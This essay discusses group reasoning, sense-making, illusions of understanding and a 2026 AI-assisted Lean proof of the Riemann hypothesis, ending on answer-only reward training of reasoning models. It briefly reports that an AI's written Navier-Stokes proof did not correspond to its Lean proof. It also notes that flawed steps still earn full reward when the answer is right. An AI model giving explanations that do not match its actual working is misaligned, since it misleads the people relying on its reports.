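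A group can be right to become more extreme after discussion. Suppose that six jurors start out undecided, and each notices a different piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Each juror should then think him 67 per cent likely to be guilty. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the jurors should multiply the odds when they compare notes, which gives 64 to 1, or more than 98 per cent. But if all six are relying on the same witness, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 67 per cent. Jurors who already agree have little reason to check whether their evidence is independent.

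Polarisation even helped the crowd that Navajas and colleagues studied. Opinions moved closer together within groups while the groups moved further apart, and errors in different directions cancelled out when the researchers averaged the opinions. The errors would not cancel out if every group started with the same political opinion and became more extreme in the same direction.

Hearing only one side can fail to improve people's judgment, even when the speaker is skilled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology before and after they read arguments by AI models. When two models argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. When one model argued for a single answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy did not improve (51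 per cent before and 49 after). A weighted vote combining several people's judgments after a debate raised accuracy further, to 65 per cent.

Moshman now writes that groups can be either more or less rational than their members, depending partly on their size and circumstances. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discussion seems to help when people share an interest in finding the right answer but disagree about what it is.

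### Whether this reveals what reasoning evolved for

Mercier and Sperber count the success of groups as evidence that reasoning is best adapted to argument. But groups could also do well because more people catch more errors, as two proofreaders find more misprints than one. The success of groups therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning evolved for argument.

The silent classes in Lyon had as many students as the other classes, and the students could see one another's answers, but the right answer spread quickly only in the classes where students could talk. Having more people is therefore not enough. But the individual view can explain why exchanging reasons helps, since anyone who can recognise a good reason when she thinks of it herself can presumably recognise it when someone else says it. Wald and Smith's theory that reasoning evolved for solving problems together predicts this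 benefit directly.

Selective laziness is better evidence for Mercier and Sperber's view than the group experiments are, because it shows that people examine an argument more strictly when they think it is someone else's. The group experiments show that people accept good arguments from others, but they do not test whether people would have been more lenient with the same arguments if they had thought of them alone.

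These experiments also leave out the problem that Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved to solve, which is that speakers may gain by misleading their listeners. Nobody in a group working on the card puzzle gains if the others turn over the 4. The participants were more like Tomasello's hunters, who share the consequences of a bad decision. An experimenter could test something closer to this problem by secretly paying one member to talk the group into a wrong answer, and telling the others only that someone might have been paid. If the better argument still persuaded the group, the listeners would have shown the kind of vigilance the theory requires.

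## Whether people reason until they have the truth or until things make sense

A group working on the card puzzle stops when everyone accepts an answer. Someone thinking alone also has to stop at some point. She can notice whether things now make sense to her, but she cannot compare her belief with the truth to see whether it is correct.

People can see how a set of ideas fits together whether or not the ideas are true. Some philosophers call this "intelligibility" or "subjective understanding", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one of its examples, a man who thinks he is psychic sees a stranger trip and believes he caused it. His friends and family humour him, so he even has some evidence of his powers. He has finished reasoning if people reason until things make sense, but he has stopped too soon if they reason until they have the truth.

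### The urge to explain

In a chapter of the book *Explanation and Cognition*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that explanation is to forming theories as orgasm is to reproduction. Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* describes the two feelings in her account: a "hmm" of curiosity, which starts the search for an explanation, and an agreeable "aha" on finding one. People often have sex without wanting children, although the pleasure evolved because sex tends to produce them. In the same way, people may look for explanations because finding one feels good, although the feeling evolved because the search usually improves their picture of what causes what. On this view, the function of explaining has to do with truth even when the explainer only wants to stop being puzzled, and people can feel the "aha" without gaining a more accurate picture.

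Chater and Loewenstein (2016), in *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making*, compare the urge to make sense of things with the drives for food, water and warmth. The body sweats automatically, but if sweating isn't enough, discomfort makes people turn on the air conditioning. The mind likewise interprets most sights and sounds automatically. When it fails, people feel curious or uneasy and look for something that would help them make sense of what they saw or heard.

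Chater and Loewenstein measure how much sense an explanation makes by how briefly it allows someone to state the facts. The total length has two parts:

length of the explanation + length of the facts, given the explanation.

The phrase "the even numbers from 2 to 2,000" fits on one line and fully describes a list that would take several pages to copy out. A cruder explanation would be shorter but would need a list of exceptions.

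This measure is closely related to probability. In the most efficient code, an event with probability p takes −log₂ p binary digits, so a one-in-eight event takes three. If the length of each explanation reflects how probable it was before the facts were known, the explanation with the shortest total length is also the most probable afterwards. Whether making sense leads to truth therefore depends largely on whether simple explanations are more probable to start with.

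A person who wants things to make sense may still behave differently from one who wants only to be accurate. Chater and Loewenstein assume that people mind losing sense more than they enjoy gaining it. Suppose a researcher could run a decisive test of her favourite theory. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the result will fit the theory, which would add one unit of sense, and a 20 per cent chance that it will not, which would remove three. On average she expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 units. But if she minds a loss twice as much as she enjoys a gain of the same size, the sum becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and she would rather not run the test. By contrast, Tess, who opened her book to check the date of Rome's fall, could never expect checking to make her less accurate.

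The fact that people avoid information doesn't show that they are protecting the sense they have made of things. A researcher may avoid it because she fears for her reputation, as Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge. Their better evidence for a drive to make sense of things is that people spend hours on Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles, which create order but have no further importance. Chater and Loewenstein compare some electronic games to the empty calories in fast food. Most of their paper reinterprets familiar behaviour like this, which makes the drive plausible but doesn't test it against other explanations, such as the pleasure of winning.

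### Learning by explaining

If the urge to explain evolved because it helps people learn, explaining should improve learning even when nobody supplies new information. In 2010 Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo showed people eight imaginary robots of two kinds. Body shape matched the kind for six of the robots, while foot shape matched it for all eight but was harder to spot. Some participants explained why each robot might belong to its kind, while others described the robots. The explainers were more likely to discover the rule about feet. They were looking for a rule that covered every robot, so one with two exceptions did not satisfy them.

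The same habit can do harm when no such rule exists. In 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported two experiments, one about artefacts and one about people, in which explaining made learning worse because the broad pattern had exceptions.

Suppose a forager sees ten mushrooms, and colour correctly separates the poisonous from the edible in eight cases. She will make no mistakes about these ten if she memorises them all, but she will get two wrong if she explains the pattern to herself and trusts the rule. When she meets a new kind of mushroom, however, her memories of the ten will not help her, whereas the rule may still be right four times out of five. Looking for broad patterns is therefore sensible for someone who has to deal with new cases, although the exceptions can be dangerous.

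### Simple explanations and probable ones

People also like explanations with few causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to act as doctors on a planet of 750 aliens. One patient has purple spots and sore "minttels". Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. The students had to choose the most satisfying explanation.

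When Lombrozo gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. This was reasonable, because if each disease independently affects one alien in ten, 10 per cent of aliens have Tritchet's but only 1 per cent have both of the others.

In the next experiment, she told 144 students how common each disease was. In one version 50 aliens had Tritchet's, 268 had Morad's and 280 had a Humel infection. The chance that an alien has Tritchet's is

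50/750 = 6.7 per cent.

The chance that it has both of the other diseases is

268/750 × 280/750 = 13.3 per cent.

About 100 of the 750 aliens have the pair of diseases, and 50 have Tritchet's. About seven belong to both groups, so roughly 143 aliens have both symptoms. Of these, 70 per cent have the pair and 35 per cent have Tritchet's. The pair is twice as likely, yet 67 per cent of the students found Tritchet's the more satisfying explanation.

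Other students saw different numbers, with 18 students in each group:

| Aliens with Tritchet's | Aliens with both other diseases | Students choosing Tritchet's |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% |

The students responded to the odds, but more than a third still chose the single disease even when the pair of diseases was ten times as likely. Most could have done the calculation, since 69 per cent solved a similar problem when Lombrozo asked them to.

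Lombrozo found that the group as a whole behaved roughly like one ideal reasoner who started out thinking the simple explanation, Tritchet's, four times as likely as the other. Since the odds were 2 to 1 against Tritchet's, this reasoner would end up favouring it by 4 to 2, or 67 per cent, exactly the share of students who chose it. But the calculation treats the share of students as one person's confidence, and anyone who thought Tritchet's twice as likely should choose it every time. Perhaps some students went by simplicity and others by the numbers, but each made only one choice, which is not enough to tell.

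The students' preference also affected their beliefs about the facts. In a third experiment, 108 people saw the test results of individual aliens on a screen instead of reading totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as Tritchet's, those who chose Tritchet's anyway estimated on average that 19 per cent of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8 per cent, close to the true figure of 6.7. When the odds against Tritchet's were lower, the two groups' estimates did not differ, so Lombrozo thinks people chose the explanation first and overestimated how common the disease was as a result.

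Lombrozo's last experiment partly answers the objection that these students made no mistake because "satisfying" does not mean "probable". She used the version in which 73 aliens have both of the other diseases, where 61 per cent had chosen Tritchet's. When she asked a new group for the most *likely* explanation, 46 per cent still chose it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when she asked for the most satisfying explanation and told students outright that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17 per cent chose Tritchet's. Most of these students rejected the simple explanation when they could see it was less probable, even though she hadn't asked them about probability. This suggests that people use simplicity mainly as a clue when they are unsure of the odds.

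People also don't always prefer simple explanations. Liquin and Lombrozo tested 544 adults in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* and found that the preference depends on how the causes and effects are connected. A more complicated story can also seem more likely because it explains more. In the 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations as more likely than a break in relations alone. This is the same mistake as in their bank-teller question, but here the added detail gives a reason for the event.

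### Explaining how a zip works

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people understand things as well as they think they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. When they rated themselves again after writing a step-by-step account of how four of them work, their ratings fell. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave further ratings.

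Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers estimated its size from their data at about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means about 69 per cent of people's first ratings are higher than the average rating after explaining.

The drop was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots or recipes. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Mongolia knows at once whether she can. But she can picture a zip's slider and teeth and has closed zips thousands of times, so she may not notice that she doesn't know how the slider locks the teeth together until she has to explain it.

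Part of the drop may occur because people change how they interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?" A person who can pair her phone with a speaker may rate her understanding highly if she interprets the question that way, then lower her rating after trying to write about radio waves. Rozenblit and Keil's training with examples should have reduced this confusion, but probably didn't eliminate it.

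Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. So a failed explanation may make people more modest in general, not just about the topic they failed to explain. Graduates still overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, perhaps because they think they ought to know them. Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 students in Colombia on events from national history. They expected more overconfidence about events that people feel they should be able to explain, especially when the students also had to remember patterns and syllables. Neither factor had a direct effect. Students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated their understanding more, but the researchers found this only in a later, exploratory analysis.

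These participants lowered their ratings without anyone arguing with them, which shows that people can find gaps in their own understanding. But they did so only after an experimenter asked for an explanation, and a child who keeps asking "how?" has much the same effect.

### When the feeling misleads

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. People can have the feeling without a good explanation, or the reverse. He attributed the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think one could have predicted something after learning how it turned out. Trout's *Start Making Sense* uses the example of the medieval theory that foul air causes disease, which gave people a sense of understanding just as germ theory does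 now.

Getting the right answer does not guarantee understanding either. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe how someone asked Isaac Newton in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable. Newton calculated the answer correctly, but his explanation for it was wrong and would have led to mistakes on slightly different versions of the problem. Shiffrin and colleagues think that most scientists understand less than they believe, and that a satisfying explanation can discourage them from looking deeper. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that an incomplete explanation need not involve an illusion if scientists treat it as provisional. This seems right, but scientists who call all theories provisional may still feel no urge to examine their own.

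Shiffrin and colleagues also describe an illusion in listeners, who may assume that the person explaining understands the subject and has told them all of it. AI models could easily produce this illusion because they can explain almost anything fluently. Someone who finds a chatbot's explanation of how a zip works clear could close the window and test her understanding by writing out the steps, as Rozenblit and Keil had their participants do.

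Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen suggests that they treat confusion as a signal to continue and clarity as a signal to stop. He thinks this is usually reasonable, but anyone who can produce a feeling of clarity artificially can exploit it.

Nguyen says that real understanding allows people to sort things into categories, connect them, explain new cases and tell others about them. A conspiracy theory gives its believers an exaggerated sense of doing all this. It explains every event and makes everyone either an ally or an enemy. Its inventor can make it as clear as he likes because he does not have to make it fit the facts. Official scores can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to deceive. The Human Development Index sums up a country's quality of life in one number,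 and a reader who has seen the ranking may feel no need to ask what went into it.

Trout wants people to ignore the feeling that things make sense and rely on tests and predictions. Nguyen accepts this for science, which many people carry on over generations, but not for a voter who must decide by election day. He supposes, without claiming to have proved it, that clarity stops inquiry, which would explain why conspiracy theories and scores are so appealing. Other things could also explain their appeal, such as the comfort of belonging to a group, so the case for his supposition is still fairly weak.

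### Explanatory virtues and probability

Trout's criticism would matter less if the features that make explanations satisfying were good signs of truth. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that they can be. They start from Bayes's rule, which says that the probability of an explanation, given the facts, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the facts. They then split the second of these into two factors. For an explanation E and facts x₁ and x₂, the probability of E given the facts is proportional to

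P(E) × [P(x₁|E) × P(x₂|E)] × [P(x₁ and x₂|E) / (P(x₁|E) × P(x₂|E))].

The middle factor, "descriptiveness", measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. The last factor, "co-explanation", measures how much better it predicts the facts together than one would expect if they were unrelated. Simplicity belongs in P(E). Someone without numbers can still notice that an explanation is simple, fits each fact and ties the facts together. If she gives each of these its proper weight, she will reach the same conclusion as she would by using Bayes's rule.

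The difficulty is getting the weights right. Suppose two ministers resign on the same day, and there are two possible explanations. Under either one, each minister had a 10 per cent chance of resigning. If the resignations are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 per cent. If the ministers are hiding a shared scandal, they will nearly always resign together, so the chance of both is 9 per cent. The two explanations predict each resignation equally well, but the scandal scores nine times higher on co-explanation. If the odds of a scandal were 1:50 beforehand, they are now 9:50, or about 15 per cent. Somebody who gives co-explanation double weight will square the nine and get 81:50, or 62 per cent. The joint resignation is real evidence of a scandal, but by overweighting it she comes to believe the less probable explanation.

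Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain conspiracy theories partly in this way. These theories connect facts that otherwise look like coincidences, and their believers give too little weight to how complicated the hidden arrangements would have to be. People who overgeneralise make a similar mistake, because they value a single pattern more than getting each case right. But people do not always overvalue connections. In one experiment, participants had to explain why a woman painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug over one that she had obsessive-compulsive disorder, even though the disorder would also have linked her behaviour to many other things she might do.

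The theory shows that weighing explanatory virtues can substitute for calculating probabilities, but not that people usually weigh them well. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that the right balance among the virtues varies with the subject. Almost any mistake could come from some wrong set of weights, so to test the theory, researchers would need to estimate a person's weights from one set of problems and use them to predict her mistakes on another.

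### What people are after when they stop

The evidence best fits the view that people want the truth and use the feeling that things make sense to judge whether they have found it. Lombrozo's students abandoned the simple explanation when they could see the odds. If they had wanted simplicity for its own sake, seeing the odds should have made no difference. The feeling itself also seems unlikely to be the goal, since few people curious about the tides would take a pill that made them feel they understood them but taught them nothing.

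Still, people can want more than a true answer. The student with the triangle already had the true answer and wanted to see why it was true. Puzzle lovers also seem to enjoy putting things in order, whether or not the result is useful. But wanting to understand is different from wanting to feel that one understands, and the participants who struggled to explain how a zip works found that they had only felt they understood it.

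It is less certain how often the feeling ends inquiry. Rozenblit and Keil measured people's ratings and did not check whether those who felt sure of their understanding stopped looking for information. An experiment could give two groups the same incomplete explanation, one in clear prose and one in clumsy prose, and let them read further for as long as they liked. If Nguyen is right, the readers of the clear version should stop sooner. The experimenter could then tell these readers that the explanation reads smoothly because an editor polished it. Those who use clarity as a clue to the truth should go back and read more, while those who wanted only the feeling would have no reason to.

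## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

In November 2026 mathematicians had a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them could follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had produced it by working with the company's model, Claude. A conspiracy theory is the opposite case, because it can make sense to its believers without being true.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function:

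ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dunn (2026) shows in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* how Leonhard Euler got the same total from the prime numbers alone, by multiplying 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) by 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ), 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) and so on. The function therefore contains information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann's hypothesis is that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. A zero anywhere else would make the distribution of the primes more irregular.

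### How a computer checks a proof

De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that published proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually explain their trust in such proofs by saying that somebody could in principle write them out as formal proofs, in which every definition, rule and inference is explicit.

A textbook might prove that two even numbers have an even sum by writing "2m + 2n = 2(m + n)". A formal proof first defines a number as even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. It then uses m and n for the two numbers' values of k, cites the rule for taking 2 outside the brackets, and gives m + n as the value of k for the sum. A program can check each step by comparing symbols, much as someone who knows no Italian can check that two Italian sentences are identical.

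Lean is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone understands the idea behind it. But the kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people meant to prove. If a file defined "prime number" wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof about something else.

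### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) puts the number of results at 377. The most important result was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. The proof introduced no new concepts but connected old ones in a way that surprised experts, and number theorists had worked through it within two weeks.

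The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November was much harder to read. It was a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files. It also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a family of related functions. Specialists could not make sense of the note. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

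That was a good reason. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four:

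- *Is the formal statement the right one?* It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
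- *Could it be exploiting a fault in Lean?* Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own, which assume set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians have more reason to be certain of it than of most published theorems. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes. A person reading one line every second without sleeping would need more than six months.

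Alpöge did not fully understand the proof either. In his note, he writes that he guided Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He released only the Lean code because he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and thought the written version unreadable. He wrote in the note that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 pages.

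### What people can follow so far

By early December, mathematicians could explain the end of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not its beginning. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from that estimate.

Those steps are easier to picture than the estimate. The irregularities in the primes up to x behave like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. A zero with real part σ produces a wave whose height grows roughly like x to the power σ. According to the estimate, a certain sum over primes stays below a limit that grows only slightly faster than √x, throughout stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out. When x is 10¹², √x is a million, but x to the power 0.6 is about 16 million. A zero with real part 0.6 would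 therefore eventually push the sum over the limit, unless the waves from other zeros cancelled its wave, which the proof also has to rule out. So no zero has a real part greater than ½. These zeros lie symmetrically about the line at ½, so none has a smaller real part either.

A reader who follows this can see why the estimate is enough but not why it holds. The proof of the estimate uses chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each chain has about √x links, or about a million when x is 10¹².

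The fullest account in ordinary mathematical language is Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems. It derives Riemann's hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a shorter derivation and states that it omits the crucial arithmetic bound. The Lean code contains a complete proof, so these gaps in the explanation do not cast doubt on the theorem.

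The code is also getting shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians who already knew that the hypothesis was true crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

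### The case that mathematics is for understanding

Mathematicians had a similar experience fifty years earlier with the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Suppose some map needed five, and take one with the fewest countries. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could merge it with a neighbour. The new map would have fewer countries, so four colours would be enough. We could then restore the country and give it a colour that none of its three neighbours had. So the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

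In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken listed well over a thousand patterns that such a map could not contain, for similar but more complicated reasons, and showed that every map contains at least one of them. They needed a computer to check the cases. People could understand the strategy, but nobody could hold all the cases in mind or see why they all worked out.

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston wrote that the controversy over this proof had little to do with doubts about whether it was right. Mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not just know that it was. Early in his own career, Thurston had proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that others left the field because they thought he was using up its problems, though he thought plenty of interesting questions remained.

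In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis draws on his own career to develop Thurston's view. He considers one of his best theorems shockingly easy to prove, because the hard part was finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians adopted this language, and it appears in a 700-page book. But he owes his reputation to solving a classical problem with one of the definitions. He thinks the profession rewards theorems and undervalues the concepts and intuitions that produce them. If he is right, a machine that proves theorems could take away what mathematicians compete for without replacing the most important part of their work. In a post quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

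Bessis is right that a list of theorems is a poor measure of understanding. His example also shows that theorems can test understanding, since solving an old problem was good evidence that his definitions were worth having. It is also unclear whether concepts will remain a human speciality. Alpöge credits Claude with more than routine details, including the startling suggestion that the chains should have √x links.

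In *Live from ICM 2026*, a panel that Quanta recorded in July, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh compared his work to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. He said mathematicians know what is right long before they fill in the details. In Alpöge's case, by contrast, the details were complete but hardly anyone had an intuition about them.

De Toffoli and Duede make the stronger claim that a proof should be something people can share and understand. A proof traditionally lets each reader believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle the reader can check the proof alone. Someone who accepted the Riemann hypothesis because Lean had verified a proof of it would seem to be taking the word of a source, although a very reliable one.

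This describes a real loss, but Alpöge's file could still be a proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without taking Anthropic's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians regularly trust one another about work outside their own fields. If a proof has to be intelligible, the file could become a proof years from now, unchanged, when somebody learns to read it. It seems simpler to call it a proof that people do not yet understand.

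David Holmes, one of the mathematicians behind a declaration on the use of AI, told Quanta Magazine that the author of a proof traditionally had the idea, took responsibility for it, would be embarrassed by a mistake and could answer questions. Lean removes most of the need for somebody to vouch for the logic, but it cannot explain why a step is there. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, asks contributors to disclose how much of their AI-written text they understand.

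The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that AI companies were putting validity above clarity and understanding. It also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but this objection became much weaker once the Lean community finished its checks. Its better argument is that the hypothesis mattered because it guided more than a century of mathematics, and a proof nobody understands cannot guide anyone in the same way.

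### The case for a checked proof

Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even to people who will never understand the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for whether a number n is prime that tries a series of smaller numbers called bases. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, every odd composite number fails the test for some base below 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, that means trying at most about 106,000 bases. Other tests were already guaranteed to give the right answer, but now this one is too, and a programmer can rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is. Other mathematicians can build on the theorem in the same way, since a later proof in Lean can cite it in a single line.

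A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Emily Riehl suggested on Science Friday that when an argument is too hard for people to follow, there is a case for throwing away an AI's proof in ordinary language and asking for a formal one instead.

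Understanding can also come later. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu reports that Terence Tao separates generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. On the day the Riemann proof appeared, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Digestion can be quick. Alex Kontorovich told the panel recorded by Quanta Magazine that when an AI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, mathematicians used its ideas to settle an unrelated problem within a week.

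AI can help explain proofs, as it did with Rubinstein's draft. An AI model also wrote Dunn's introduction to the zeta function. But the explanation may not match the proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, but the two did not correspond, so checking the Lean proof did not show that the written argument was sound. A plausible explanation of a proof that actually works another way would be a kind of rationalisation. One safeguard is to link each part of an explanation to the code it describes, as the illustrated guide to Alpöge's proof does.

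A simple explanation does not always follow a proof, as the four-colour theorem shows. Twenty-one years after Appel and Haken's proof, a new team reduced the list of patterns to 633 but still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which removed any remaining doubt about the theorem but did not make it easier to see why four colours are enough. Sernau's team shortened the Riemann proof far more in five days, which is encouraging, but its 76,000 lines of code still don't explain why the result is true.

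### What carries over to other reasoning

If mathematicians had wanted only to know whether Riemann's hypothesis is true, they could have stopped on 21 November, but many began studying the proof instead. This is good evidence that people can want to understand something they are already sure of. It does not show that they care less about truth, since specialists would have ignored Alpöge's note if the Lean code had failed. A veritist could add that mathematicians are studying the proof partly to find methods for proving other theorems.

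The case also bears on Dutilh Novaes's account of proof as a dialogue in which Prover has to satisfy Skeptic. She thought that Prover's steps had to be small enough for the audience to follow. A patient reader could check any one of the tiny steps in a formal proof, yet nobody can follow the whole proof. Lean resembles a Skeptic who looks for errors but never asks for an explanation. To understand a proof, people also need to see which steps matter and how they fit together, and the rules of logic don't require Prover to explain this.

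Mathematics is unusual in allowing such a complete check. Its statements can be exact, and a proof needs no outside evidence. Collas (2026) writes that a proof "answers to no one's permission", and people who distrusted Anthropic could test the company's result themselves. A historian who wants to know who was responsible for the Haymarket bomb has no equivalent of Lean. Other historians find her mistakes by following her reasons and comparing them with the documents, so understanding a historical argument is a large part of checking it. If an AI system gave her 60,000 pages arguing that one man had planned the attack, she would have to understand the argument before accepting its conclusion, or else take the system's word for it.

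## What the reasoning of AI models is trained for

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, most of it by people. Its developers then train it further on problems with known answers. They choose what to reward in this training, whereas nobody recorded what reasoning did for our ancestors. In one common method, the reward depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct.

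### Rewarding only the answer

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, used this method to train small models on a number game called Countdown. One puzzle is to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each attempt earned

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format.

Accuracy is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Format is 1 if the model puts its working and its answer between the required markers, and 0 otherwise.

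In each round of training, the model makes many attempts, with some randomness so that they differ. Suppose it makes four attempts at this puzzle:

| Final answer | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 25 + 3 × 4 − 30 = 7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| None, and no markers | 0 | −0.3 |

The average reward is 0.3. The training program then slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model. Everything the model wrote in the first attempt becomes more likely, and everything it wrote in the other three becomes less likely. (Kim and colleagues compared each reward with a running estimate of what the model could expect, not with the average of a group, but the principle is the same.)

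The steps affect the reward only through the answer. If the first attempt had contained "5 + 3 = 9" and "9 × 4 = 32", the two mistakes would have cancelled out and the attempt would still have earned 1.0.

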